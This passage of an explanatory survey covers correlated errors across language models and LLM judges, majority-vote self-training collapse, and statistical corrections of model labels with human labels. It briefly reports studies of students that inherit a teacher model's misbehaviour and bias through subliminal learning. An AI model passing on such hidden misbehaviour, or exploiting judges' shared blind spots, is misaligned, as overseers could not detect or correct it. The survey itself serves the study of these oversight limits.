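|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama scored 52.1%, so it cannot have lost all its accuracy on 53.8% of the problems. Either it lost only part of its accuracy on many of them, or the score comes from an earlier point in training. Qwen3 gained the most and was hardly damaged, because its majority answer was already right on most problems.

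Once a wrong answer consistently won the vote, the model rarely recovered, because right answers no longer earned a reward and soon stopped appearing. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer at first won the vote about 58% of the time, but it almost never did by the last third of training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Developers are also least likely to have an answer key for these harder problems.

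In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed many rewards of this kind, including some based on a model's confidence, and found that all of them push the model further towards the answers it already favours. This helps if the model's confident answers tend to be right and does harm if they tend to be wrong. Every method they tested improved the model at first and later made it worse, and the timing depended more on the model's initial beliefs than on the details of the method. The exception was training on small datasets, which did not cause a collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

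More votes per problem would not necessarily help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in a majority label into the part caused by sampling a limited number of answers and the part that would remain with unlimited answers. If the model is right 55% of the time, going from 21 to 201 votes lowers the chance of a wrong label from about 32% to about 8%. But if it is right 45% of the time, the same increase raises that chance from 68% to 92%. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting this second kind of error generally requires outside supervision.

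Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one training step to the next, a warning sign that requires no answer key. While the majority answer changes frequently, the right answer may still be in contention, so their method reduces the reward for the majority answer and gives a small one to other common answers. It also skips some updates on problems where a contested answer has since become dominant. The method cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the majority answer also stops changing when the right answer wins, so the method can't be used to identify which settled answers are wrong.

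Training for agreement also makes agreement less informative. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster when a Qwen model trained on its own votes than when it trained on correct answers, with no gain in accuracy. After such training, a 90% vote for an answer may reflect only the training, even if it might have been fair evidence before. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when.

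### Different models, the same mistakes

Asking a different model might expose a mistake, because a model from another company need not have the same wrong beliefs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

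| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. But this doesn't explain why some pairs agree much more than others. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same basic design or a similar size. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models still had more errors in common.

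These shared mistakes distort a judge's scores. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct, and will mark down a better model that avoids the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones.

They also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Not all of these rejections were errors, since every firm had the same job description and some applicants really were less suitable. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected couldn't count on a different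 result from the next firm's model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The simplest version of the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

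so if the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against 41%.

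Student models also tend to gain less from a supervisor's labels when the two models are more similar. Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on fifteen language tasks, using the same kind of weak-to-strong training as Burns and colleagues. The correlation between the models' similarity before training and the student's improvement was −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. After allowing for those, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in the gains.

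A supervisor that makes different mistakes from its student can teach it something new. Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student on correct labels. Of the test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% correctly. This suggests that some of the supervisor's knowledge had passed to them. The study can't prove that similarity between supervisor and student reduces the gains, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

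Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, checking one model's answer against another's will become less useful as models improve.

### How much a second opinion is worth

The value of a second opinion depends on the models' error rates and on how strongly their errors are correlated. False agreement occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and record each model's verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The product of the two records is 1 only when both models are wrong, so

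covariance = P(both wrong) − p₁p₂

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a record that is 1 with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models accept 10% of false claims, each standard deviation is 0.3, and the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r. The table shows the rate of false agreement at this error rate and two others.

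| Each model's error rate | Unrelated errors | r = 0.26 | r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they agree on a wrong answer more than four times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 makes false agreement a little less common, but halving both models' error rates reduces it more.

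A developer usually wants to know how likely a claim is to be false after both models have accepted it. Suppose half of the claims are false, and the models' error rate and correlation are the same for true and false claims. With one model, 10% of the accepted claims are false. Requiring a second model to accept them too would reduce this to 1.2% if the two models' errors were unrelated, but only to 4.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Agreement is still evidence that a claim is true, but much weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

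### Nine judges and two votes

The same correlation limits what a developer can gain from a panel of judges. If K votes each have variance v and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is v × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. The average of n independent votes would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

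Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth less than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, votes. By the same formula, twenty draws of an elicited prior with error correlations of at least 0.92 are worth less than 1.1 independent draws.

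The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other datasets it did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when they voted unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

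Giving more weight to the accurate judges hardly helped. Standard methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Shared difficulty explained little of the correlation, although Kohli could only group the items by how much people disagreed about them. A third of the items came from the most disputed group, where the "correct" answer may have won by a narrow margin, so some of the shared errors there may be reasonable alternative readings of the sentences.

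### Contradictions as evidence of shared errors

These calculations need the error rates and the correlation, which can't be measured without correct answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked how much shared error they could find without correct answers. They studied fifteen open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters.

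Their method pairs each claim with a complementary one, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they ask separately whether sixty-one is smaller or larger than seventy-two. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

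Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they both accept the true claim too. The lower bound on the rate of false agreement is then 6%, but the actual rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim, so the models did not both contradict themselves. The worst cases are consistent errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These verdicts look exactly like correct ones with the claims swapped, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can raise the bound without an assumption about which claims are true.

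How many shared errors the method catches depends on how the models make their mistakes. In the models' written answers, it caught 71% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. But many models tended to say yes to everything, which produces contradictions. With this tendency removed, the method caught only 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, still with it removed, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models typically both accepted were false, and the method could prove this for only 2% to 11%.

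Linear probes trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradict themselves, and with these probes the method caught as little as 5% of the shared errors. This is a reason for caution about methods such as internal coherence maximisation, which remove contradictions while choosing the labels. A later search for contradictions would find few, whether the labels were right or consistently wrong.

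Mixing model families brought little benefit. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, and these models' below-average accuracy made mixed pairs look worse. Even without them, mixing families reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair's errors than by checking who made the models.

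Probes also had fewer shared errors than written answers (9.1% of false claims compared with 13.3%) because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to find false agreements among the claims that two models had both accepted. On data like its training data, it ranked a random false agreement above a random correct one 82% of the time. A reviewer who checked the tenth of claims it rated most suspicious would find that 31% to 48% were false agreements, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. On a dataset the detector had not seen, the 82% fell to an average of 64% to 66%, and for some pairs of models it did worse than guessing.

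A simpler check, which flags claims where either probe's score was close to the borderline, did better on new data. It ranked pairs correctly 71% or 77% of the time, depending on the type of probe, and needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. But it relies on the models being less confident when they are wrong, so it is least useful when both are confident in the same error.

### Judges of a different design

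If models from different companies make the same mistakes, a judge that works differently might not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Both kinds of judge marked work against rubrics, or lists of criteria. Their 5,003 judgements covered material that people had already marked, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies.

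The decision models were often as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two kinds of model made largely the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the errors each decision model was most confident about and checked what the language models had said in those cases.

| Decision model | Language models' verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
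|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so its resemblance to other language models is not very surprising. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

On all seven sets of material with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For the essays, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average agreement was 0.38 between Jev and the language models but 0.18 between these judges and the human marks. Some of the disagreement with people may not be error: the judges gave lower marks than people on most of these sets, and the human markers may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't mention.

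The shared mistakes also limit a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge decides the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a better judge. Even with the best possible threshold for passing cases on, this method was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The cheap judge never passed on the cases where it was confident but wrong, and the language models would have repeated most of those errors.

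## How far can human labels correct conclusions drawn from model labels?

A second language model may repeat the first one's mistakes, so researchers also have people label some of the same texts. A few hundred human labels can show how far off a model is on average. That is often enough to correct a percentage or a regression coefficient, but not to correct the label of any single text.

### How often model labels change a finding

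Social scientists label texts to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model's labels would lead to a different answer than human labels would. They gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets of tweets, news articles, survey answers and other texts that already had reference labels, mostly from people. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

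They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression with the human labels and another with each set of model labels, and checked whether the difference was statistically significant (p below 0.05) in both. The model labels could lead to four kinds of wrong conclusion. The table compares one of the best models, one of the worst, and labels assigned at random.

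| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Type II: misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Type S: finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |
| Type M: average error in the size of differences it finds correctly | 41% | 77% | – |

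The overall risk weights hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels equally, so for GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. Random labels rarely produce false positives because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produces them more than three times as often, which suggests systematic errors that affect one group of texts more than the other.

For these figures, Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and removed texts on which annotators disagreed. They also counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the human labels gave 0.04, though the two results hardly differ. Many of the errors occurred close to the 0.05 threshold like this. The false positive risk approached 70% when the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, but all the risks remained high even far from the threshold.

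### Why prompts matter little on average

The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find out what predicted wrong conclusions, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from the distance to the significance threshold and 8% from the accuracy of the labels. In one task about essays, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still had a 50% risk. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk at all.

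The type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the regression explained. But the regression included only whether a prompt had examples and whether its instructions were detailed. Neither made much difference on average after adjusting for accuracy. The wording of a prompt can still change an individual conclusion, but such changes largely cancel out in an average if some help and others harm.

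Someone who wants a certain result can try several models and prompts and report only the one that produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one of the tested combinations gave a false positive. For hypotheses with a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70% and 68%. Much of this is due to the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 26% chance of a false positive and the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one 95% of the time. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

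### Newer models

The 18 models come from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma and GPT-4o families, and the newest date from the first half of 2025. Current models are much more capable, so 31% may overstate their risk. Larger models in the study did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. The risk was 50% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 37% for the one with 8 billion and 32% for the one with 70 billion.

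Later studies include newer models but cover far fewer hypotheses. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) repeated two published analyses with eight open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Olmo 3. One analysis was of a reading programme trial with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. The eight models' scores all gave smaller positive effects, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not give the estimate closest to theirs.

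The second analysis tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. According to the human labels, it did, by 24 percentage points. Labels from both gpt-oss models led to the same conclusion, but those from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 led to the opposite one.

Yang and Wang also simulated a drug trial to show why an annotator's accuracy is a poor guide to the error in the resulting estimate. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. An annotator who was 85% accurate and made errors at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was 94% accurate but mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, and the estimate was 0.37. A third was also 94% accurate but mostly missed them in the other patients, and the estimate was 1.43.

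The most recent test, by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, includes GPT-5.5. They labelled three political datasets with several models and found that the choice of model could still reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. They conclude that researchers need to correct for labelling errors in every task. The problem therefore persists in newer models than those Baumann and colleagues tested, but three datasets are too few to estimate a current error rate.

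### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a correction that makes no assumptions about how the model errs. For a simple average, it works like this:

1. The model labels every text, and the researcher averages its labels.
2. People label a random sample of the same texts.
3. On that sample, the researcher averages the human label minus the model's label.
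4. The researcher adds this difference to the average from the first step.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 100,000 posts as hostile. On 500 randomly chosen posts, it marks 31% as hostile and people mark 24%, so the model's share is 7 points higher. Subtracting 7 points from the model's 30% gives a corrected share of 23%.

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty from both steps:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / checked posts + variance of the model's labels / all posts)

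Suppose the model and the people disagree on 13% of the checked posts. The difference is then 1 or −1 on those posts and 0 on the others, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This gives

1.96 × √(0.125/500 + 0.21/100,000) = 3.1 points

The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 24%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/500) = 3.7 points. To reach 3.1 points without the model, the researcher would need about 720 human labels, so in this example the 100,000 model labels reduce the margin as much as about 220 more human labels would. Having the model label a million posts would hardly reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 checked posts.

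Using the model's labels without correction would give an estimate of 30%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That interval is less than a tenth as wide as the one from the human labels, but it probably doesn't contain the true share.

The benefit of combining human and model labels depends on how much the differences between them vary from post to post. A small sample of human labels is enough to measure and remove a constant error. Errors that vary between posts are harder to correct, because the researcher has to estimate their average from the sample.

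A researcher can also give the model's labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every model label by a chosen number, λ:

estimate = λ × (model's average) + average on the sample of (human label − λ × model's label)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. Any fixed value keeps the estimate unbiased, and the best value never gives a wider margin than human labels alone. In the example, the best value is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 23.4% and a margin of 2.7 points.

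In the table, the shares on the 500 checked posts stay at 31% and 24%, but the rate at which the model and the people disagree varies. The margin of error from the human labels alone is 3.7 points throughout.

| Posts on which they disagree | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 13% | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 19% | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
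| 25% | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |

When the model's labels are given full weight, the estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone if the model and human labels disagree on more than about 19% of posts.

### From averages to regressions

Most research questions are about differences between groups, and a single overall correction can't remove errors that differ between those groups. Suppose half of the 100,000 posts come from supporters of party A and half from supporters of party B. The model marks 36% of A's posts and 24% of B's as hostile, a gap of 12 points. If the checked posts show that it overstates hostility by 12 points for A and 2 points for B, the corrected shares are 24% and 22%, a gap of 2 points. Subtracting the average overstatement of 7 points from both groups would have left the gap at 12 points.

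Prediction-powered inference can also correct regression coefficients. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) places it in the same family as design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, created for social scientists. Their method corrects the texts one by one before the regression:

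1. Experts label a sample of texts. The researcher decides each text's chance of selection, which must be above zero.
2. A prediction model learns to predict the expert labels from the language model's labels and other known facts, such as the author's party. It trains in several rounds, so that a text's own expert label never influences its prediction.
3. Every text gets a corrected value. For unchecked texts this is the prediction. For checked texts it is prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection.
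4. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected values.

With 500 checks among 100,000 posts, each post has a 0.005 chance of being checked, so each checked post stands for 200. If the prediction for a checked post is 0.9 and the expert says it isn't hostile, the corrected value is 0.9 − 0.9/0.005 = −179.1. This value is meaningless as a label for that post, but the post had only a 1 in 200 chance of getting it. If the post hadn't been checked, its value would have been 0.9. The average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0, which is the expert's label. Prediction errors cancel in the same way however large they are, so the regression coefficients are right on average in large samples.

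In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but without correction, 95% confidence intervals contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on 18 real datasets. In one about misinformation, a language model was 78% accurate, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the uncorrected intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time.

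Accurate model labels also made the estimates more precise. On the misinformation data, the typical error was 4.3 points after correction and 5.0 using the 100 expert labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the language model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the model's labels and 5.0 without them.

The corrected values don't help a developer who needs a correct label for each post. A classifier trained on the model's original labels will still learn their systematic errors.

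### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Using only 100 human labels gave false positives for about 10% of the hypotheses where there was no difference. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones, the rate stayed between 30% and 38%. They conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels. The hostile posts example shows why this is possible. A hundred human labels would give an estimate with a margin of about 8 points, which is wide but reflects the uncertainty, while 100,000 uncorrected model labels give a precise but wrong estimate.

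Design-based supervised learning also greatly reduced false positives. So did confidence-driven inference, a related method that has people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong and adjusts the calculation for this uneven sampling. It brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed or reversed real differences more often than mixing the labels without a correction did, by up to 60 percentage points.

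In the two-party example, if people checked 250 posts from each party and disagreed with the model on 16% of A's and 10% of B's, the corrected gap would be 2 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The correction removes the false 12-point gap, but a real gap of 4 or 5 points would usually go unnoticed too. The uncorrected labels miss fewer differences partly because their intervals are too narrow.

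With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any of the methods that used a model. This seems to conflict with the guarantee that the best λ never widens the margin, and with the gains that Egami and colleagues found. This may be because a researcher has to estimate λ, or train the prediction model, from the same small sample, which adds error. The studies also measured different things, and a slightly more precise estimate may not change whether a result is significant. When people could label only very few texts, adding labels from a strong model did reduce the overall risk.

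Better model labels can recover some of the lost precision. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera combined the labels of several open-weight models before applying design-based supervised learning, which gave narrower intervals that were still valid. They recommend including a model of a different design, because language models tend to fail on the same texts. On tweets labelled as civil or uncivil, two language models typically shared 52% of the errors that either made, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on human labels shared only 24% with the language models, and it correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five of them got wrong.

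### What the checked sample has to be like

These corrections replace assumptions about the model with assumptions about the sample. People must check texts drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities, from the collection the researcher wants to describe. If they checked only posts that the model had marked as hostile, they would find that about a third weren't hostile and lower the estimate from 30% to about 20%. But they would never see the hostile posts that the model had missed, which make the true figure 23%.

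Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model's predictions don't depend on the checked sample. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 500 human labels violates this assumption and will overestimate the agreement. Choosing the prompt using a separate set of labelled posts avoids the problem.

Each group in the comparison needs enough checked cases. If only 20 of the 500 checked posts came from a small religious minority, and the model and the people disagreed at the same rate as before, the margin for that group would be about 15 points. The theory behind the intervals is also least reliable for samples this small. Design-based supervised learning lets a researcher check a larger share of the minority's posts, as long as the calculation uses each post's actual chance of being selected.

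The human labels must also be right, because the method moves the result towards them. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 texts, with two imperfect human annotators labelling a tenth of them. The true regression coefficient was 1. Estimates from the automated labels alone, from one annotator's labels, and from design-based supervised learning with the two annotators' combined labels were all too low, by between 0.41 and 0.85. None of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Combining the annotators' labels didn't solve the problem because both tended to mislabel the same difficult texts.

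A researcher who checks only the overall share could easily miss these errors in the relationship being studied. In the simulation with the best human labels, the corrected estimate of that share was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average, even though the coefficient was badly wrong.

Chew and Williams add a second layer of checking, in which an expert reviews some of the texts that the annotators labelled, especially those on which they disagreed. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the model's. In the simulations, 94% to 96% of the resulting intervals contained the true value. When the annotators' labels were reasonably informative, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The expert must also review some texts on which the annotators agreed, because annotators who agree may have made the same mistake.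 If the expert is biased, the final result will have the same bias.

### Uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt

Many developers use a model's labels or scores without a human sample and report an ordinary confidence interval. That interval reflects the limited number of texts, but ignores the fact that another judge or another wording of the prompt would have given different labels. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures this extra variation by labelling the same texts with several judges and prompts. In simplified form, the variance of the average is

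variance between texts / number of texts + variance between prompts / number of prompts + variance between judges / number of judges

plus terms for combinations, such as judges that disagree about particular texts. Only the first of these three terms shrinks as the number of texts grows. More data can therefore make an ordinary interval more misleading, because it becomes narrower around the answer of one judge with one prompt.

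Messing demonstrated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The intervals were meant to cover the average over three judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt covered it reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt covered it at least 95% of the time.

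In a test of whether chatbot replies were safe, the choice of judge affected the average rating far more than the wording of the prompt did. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17%. The wording accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, though 12% came from its effect varying between judges. In this test and another on political texts, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been.

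Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safety ratings by an estimated 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and asking each question eight times would reduce it by only another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times the original.

Averaging over judges reduces the effect of their differences but leaves any bias they share. A random sample of human labels can correct that bias too, if the human labels are right. The sample also makes the choice of judge less important, because it is used to measure the error of the judge and prompt actually used. A poor choice of either widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the result, provided the researcher chose them before seeing the human labels.

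## How can one test whether a downstream model has taken over its supervisor's errors?

Human labels can be used to measure a supervisor's errors, but not their effect on a model trained on its output. If a classifier flags harmless comments in one dialect, it may have learned this from the supervisor, from the comments themselves or during its own pretraining. An auditor therefore has to check whether the supervisor is biased, whether the downstream model is biased, and whether the first bias caused the second. Finding both biases doesn't establish the cause, as Steed and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa showed.

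### Replacing only the supervisor

To find the cause, a developer can train the downstream model again with a different supervisor, keeping the inputs, architecture and training procedure the same. The transfer effect is the resulting change in downstream bias:

transfer effect = downstream bias with supervisor A − downstream bias with supervisor B

Here is an audit with invented numbers. To build a classifier for abusive comments, a forum has the same 20,000 comments labelled by supervisor A, supervisor B and people. It trains five classifiers on each set of labels, differing only in their random seed, which determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. It then tests them on separate comments, some in a dialect and some in standard English, that fluent speakers of the dialect have judged harmless. The bias is the percentage of dialect comments flagged minus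 the percentage of standard English comments flagged.

| Source of labels | Labeller's own bias (points) | Bias of the five classifiers (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 12 | 17, 19, 16, 20, 18 | 18 |
| Supervisor B | 6 | 9, 12, 10, 8, 11 | 10 |
| People | 5 | 7, 8, 6, 10, 9 | 8 |

Using A instead of B adds 8 points of bias. Each set of five results has a variance of 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.5/5 + 2.5/5) = 1 point, and the 95% margin is about 2.3 points. Compared with using people, using A adds 10 points and using B adds 2, which is within that margin and could be due to chance.

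Without the human labels, the forum might have attributed all 18 points to A, but 8 remain when people supply the labels. Those 8 could come from the people's own errors, the choice of comments or the classifier's pretraining. With only one seed per source, the forum might have found that B adds 6 points compared with people (12 − 6) or removes 2 (8 − 10). The five seeds still don't cover all the uncertainty, because a different sample of test comments would also change the results somewhat.

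A and B may differ in more than their treatment of dialect. For example, A might be stricter about every comment. To isolate the dialect errors, the forum could keep A's other labels, replace only those on the dialect comments, and train again. Yue and Vance did something similar when they changed a judge's verdicts on just twelve answers.

If the supervisor also writes the training text, a test needs to replace the text and the supervision separately. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this with models that had learned to misbehave in a narrow area. One model wrote the text, and another, the teacher, supplied the probabilities that the student learned to match. Students with the same teacher picked up similar patterns of misbehaviour whichever model had written the text. Christian and colleagues instead kept the supervision the same and varied the model being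 trained, using the same comparisons to train reward models from different base models.

Reading the labels cannot replace these experiments, because subliminal learning leaves no visible trace in the labels. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a student model acquired part of its supervisor's visual preference from numerical labels for an unrelated task. Even after the researchers removed the names of animals, the biased student's wording was closer to the supervisor's on 168 examples, a control student's was closer on 71, and the two tied on 95.

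### Changing one thing in the input

A paired-input test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a job application, and compares the scores for the two versions. The same pairs can test both the supervisor and the downstream model.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a large test of this kind for judges. It covers twelve biases in four groups:

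- style, such as length, citations, attractive formatting, confidence or flattery
- context, such as a note that 90% of people prefer one of the replies
- the order of the replies
- identity, such as a reply that begins "I am a woman"

They started with pairs in which people had preferred one reply, and made a change that should favour the other. For example, a language model might add citations to the worse reply and remove them from the better one. A stronger model then discarded rewritten pairs in which the change had affected which reply was really better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining style pairs and found that the better reply was still better in 97. The measure of bias is

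bias sensitivity = correct verdicts that became wrong / all originally correct verdicts

The table shows results for three general-purpose models and two reward models, all now old.

| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Bias sensitivity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
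| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
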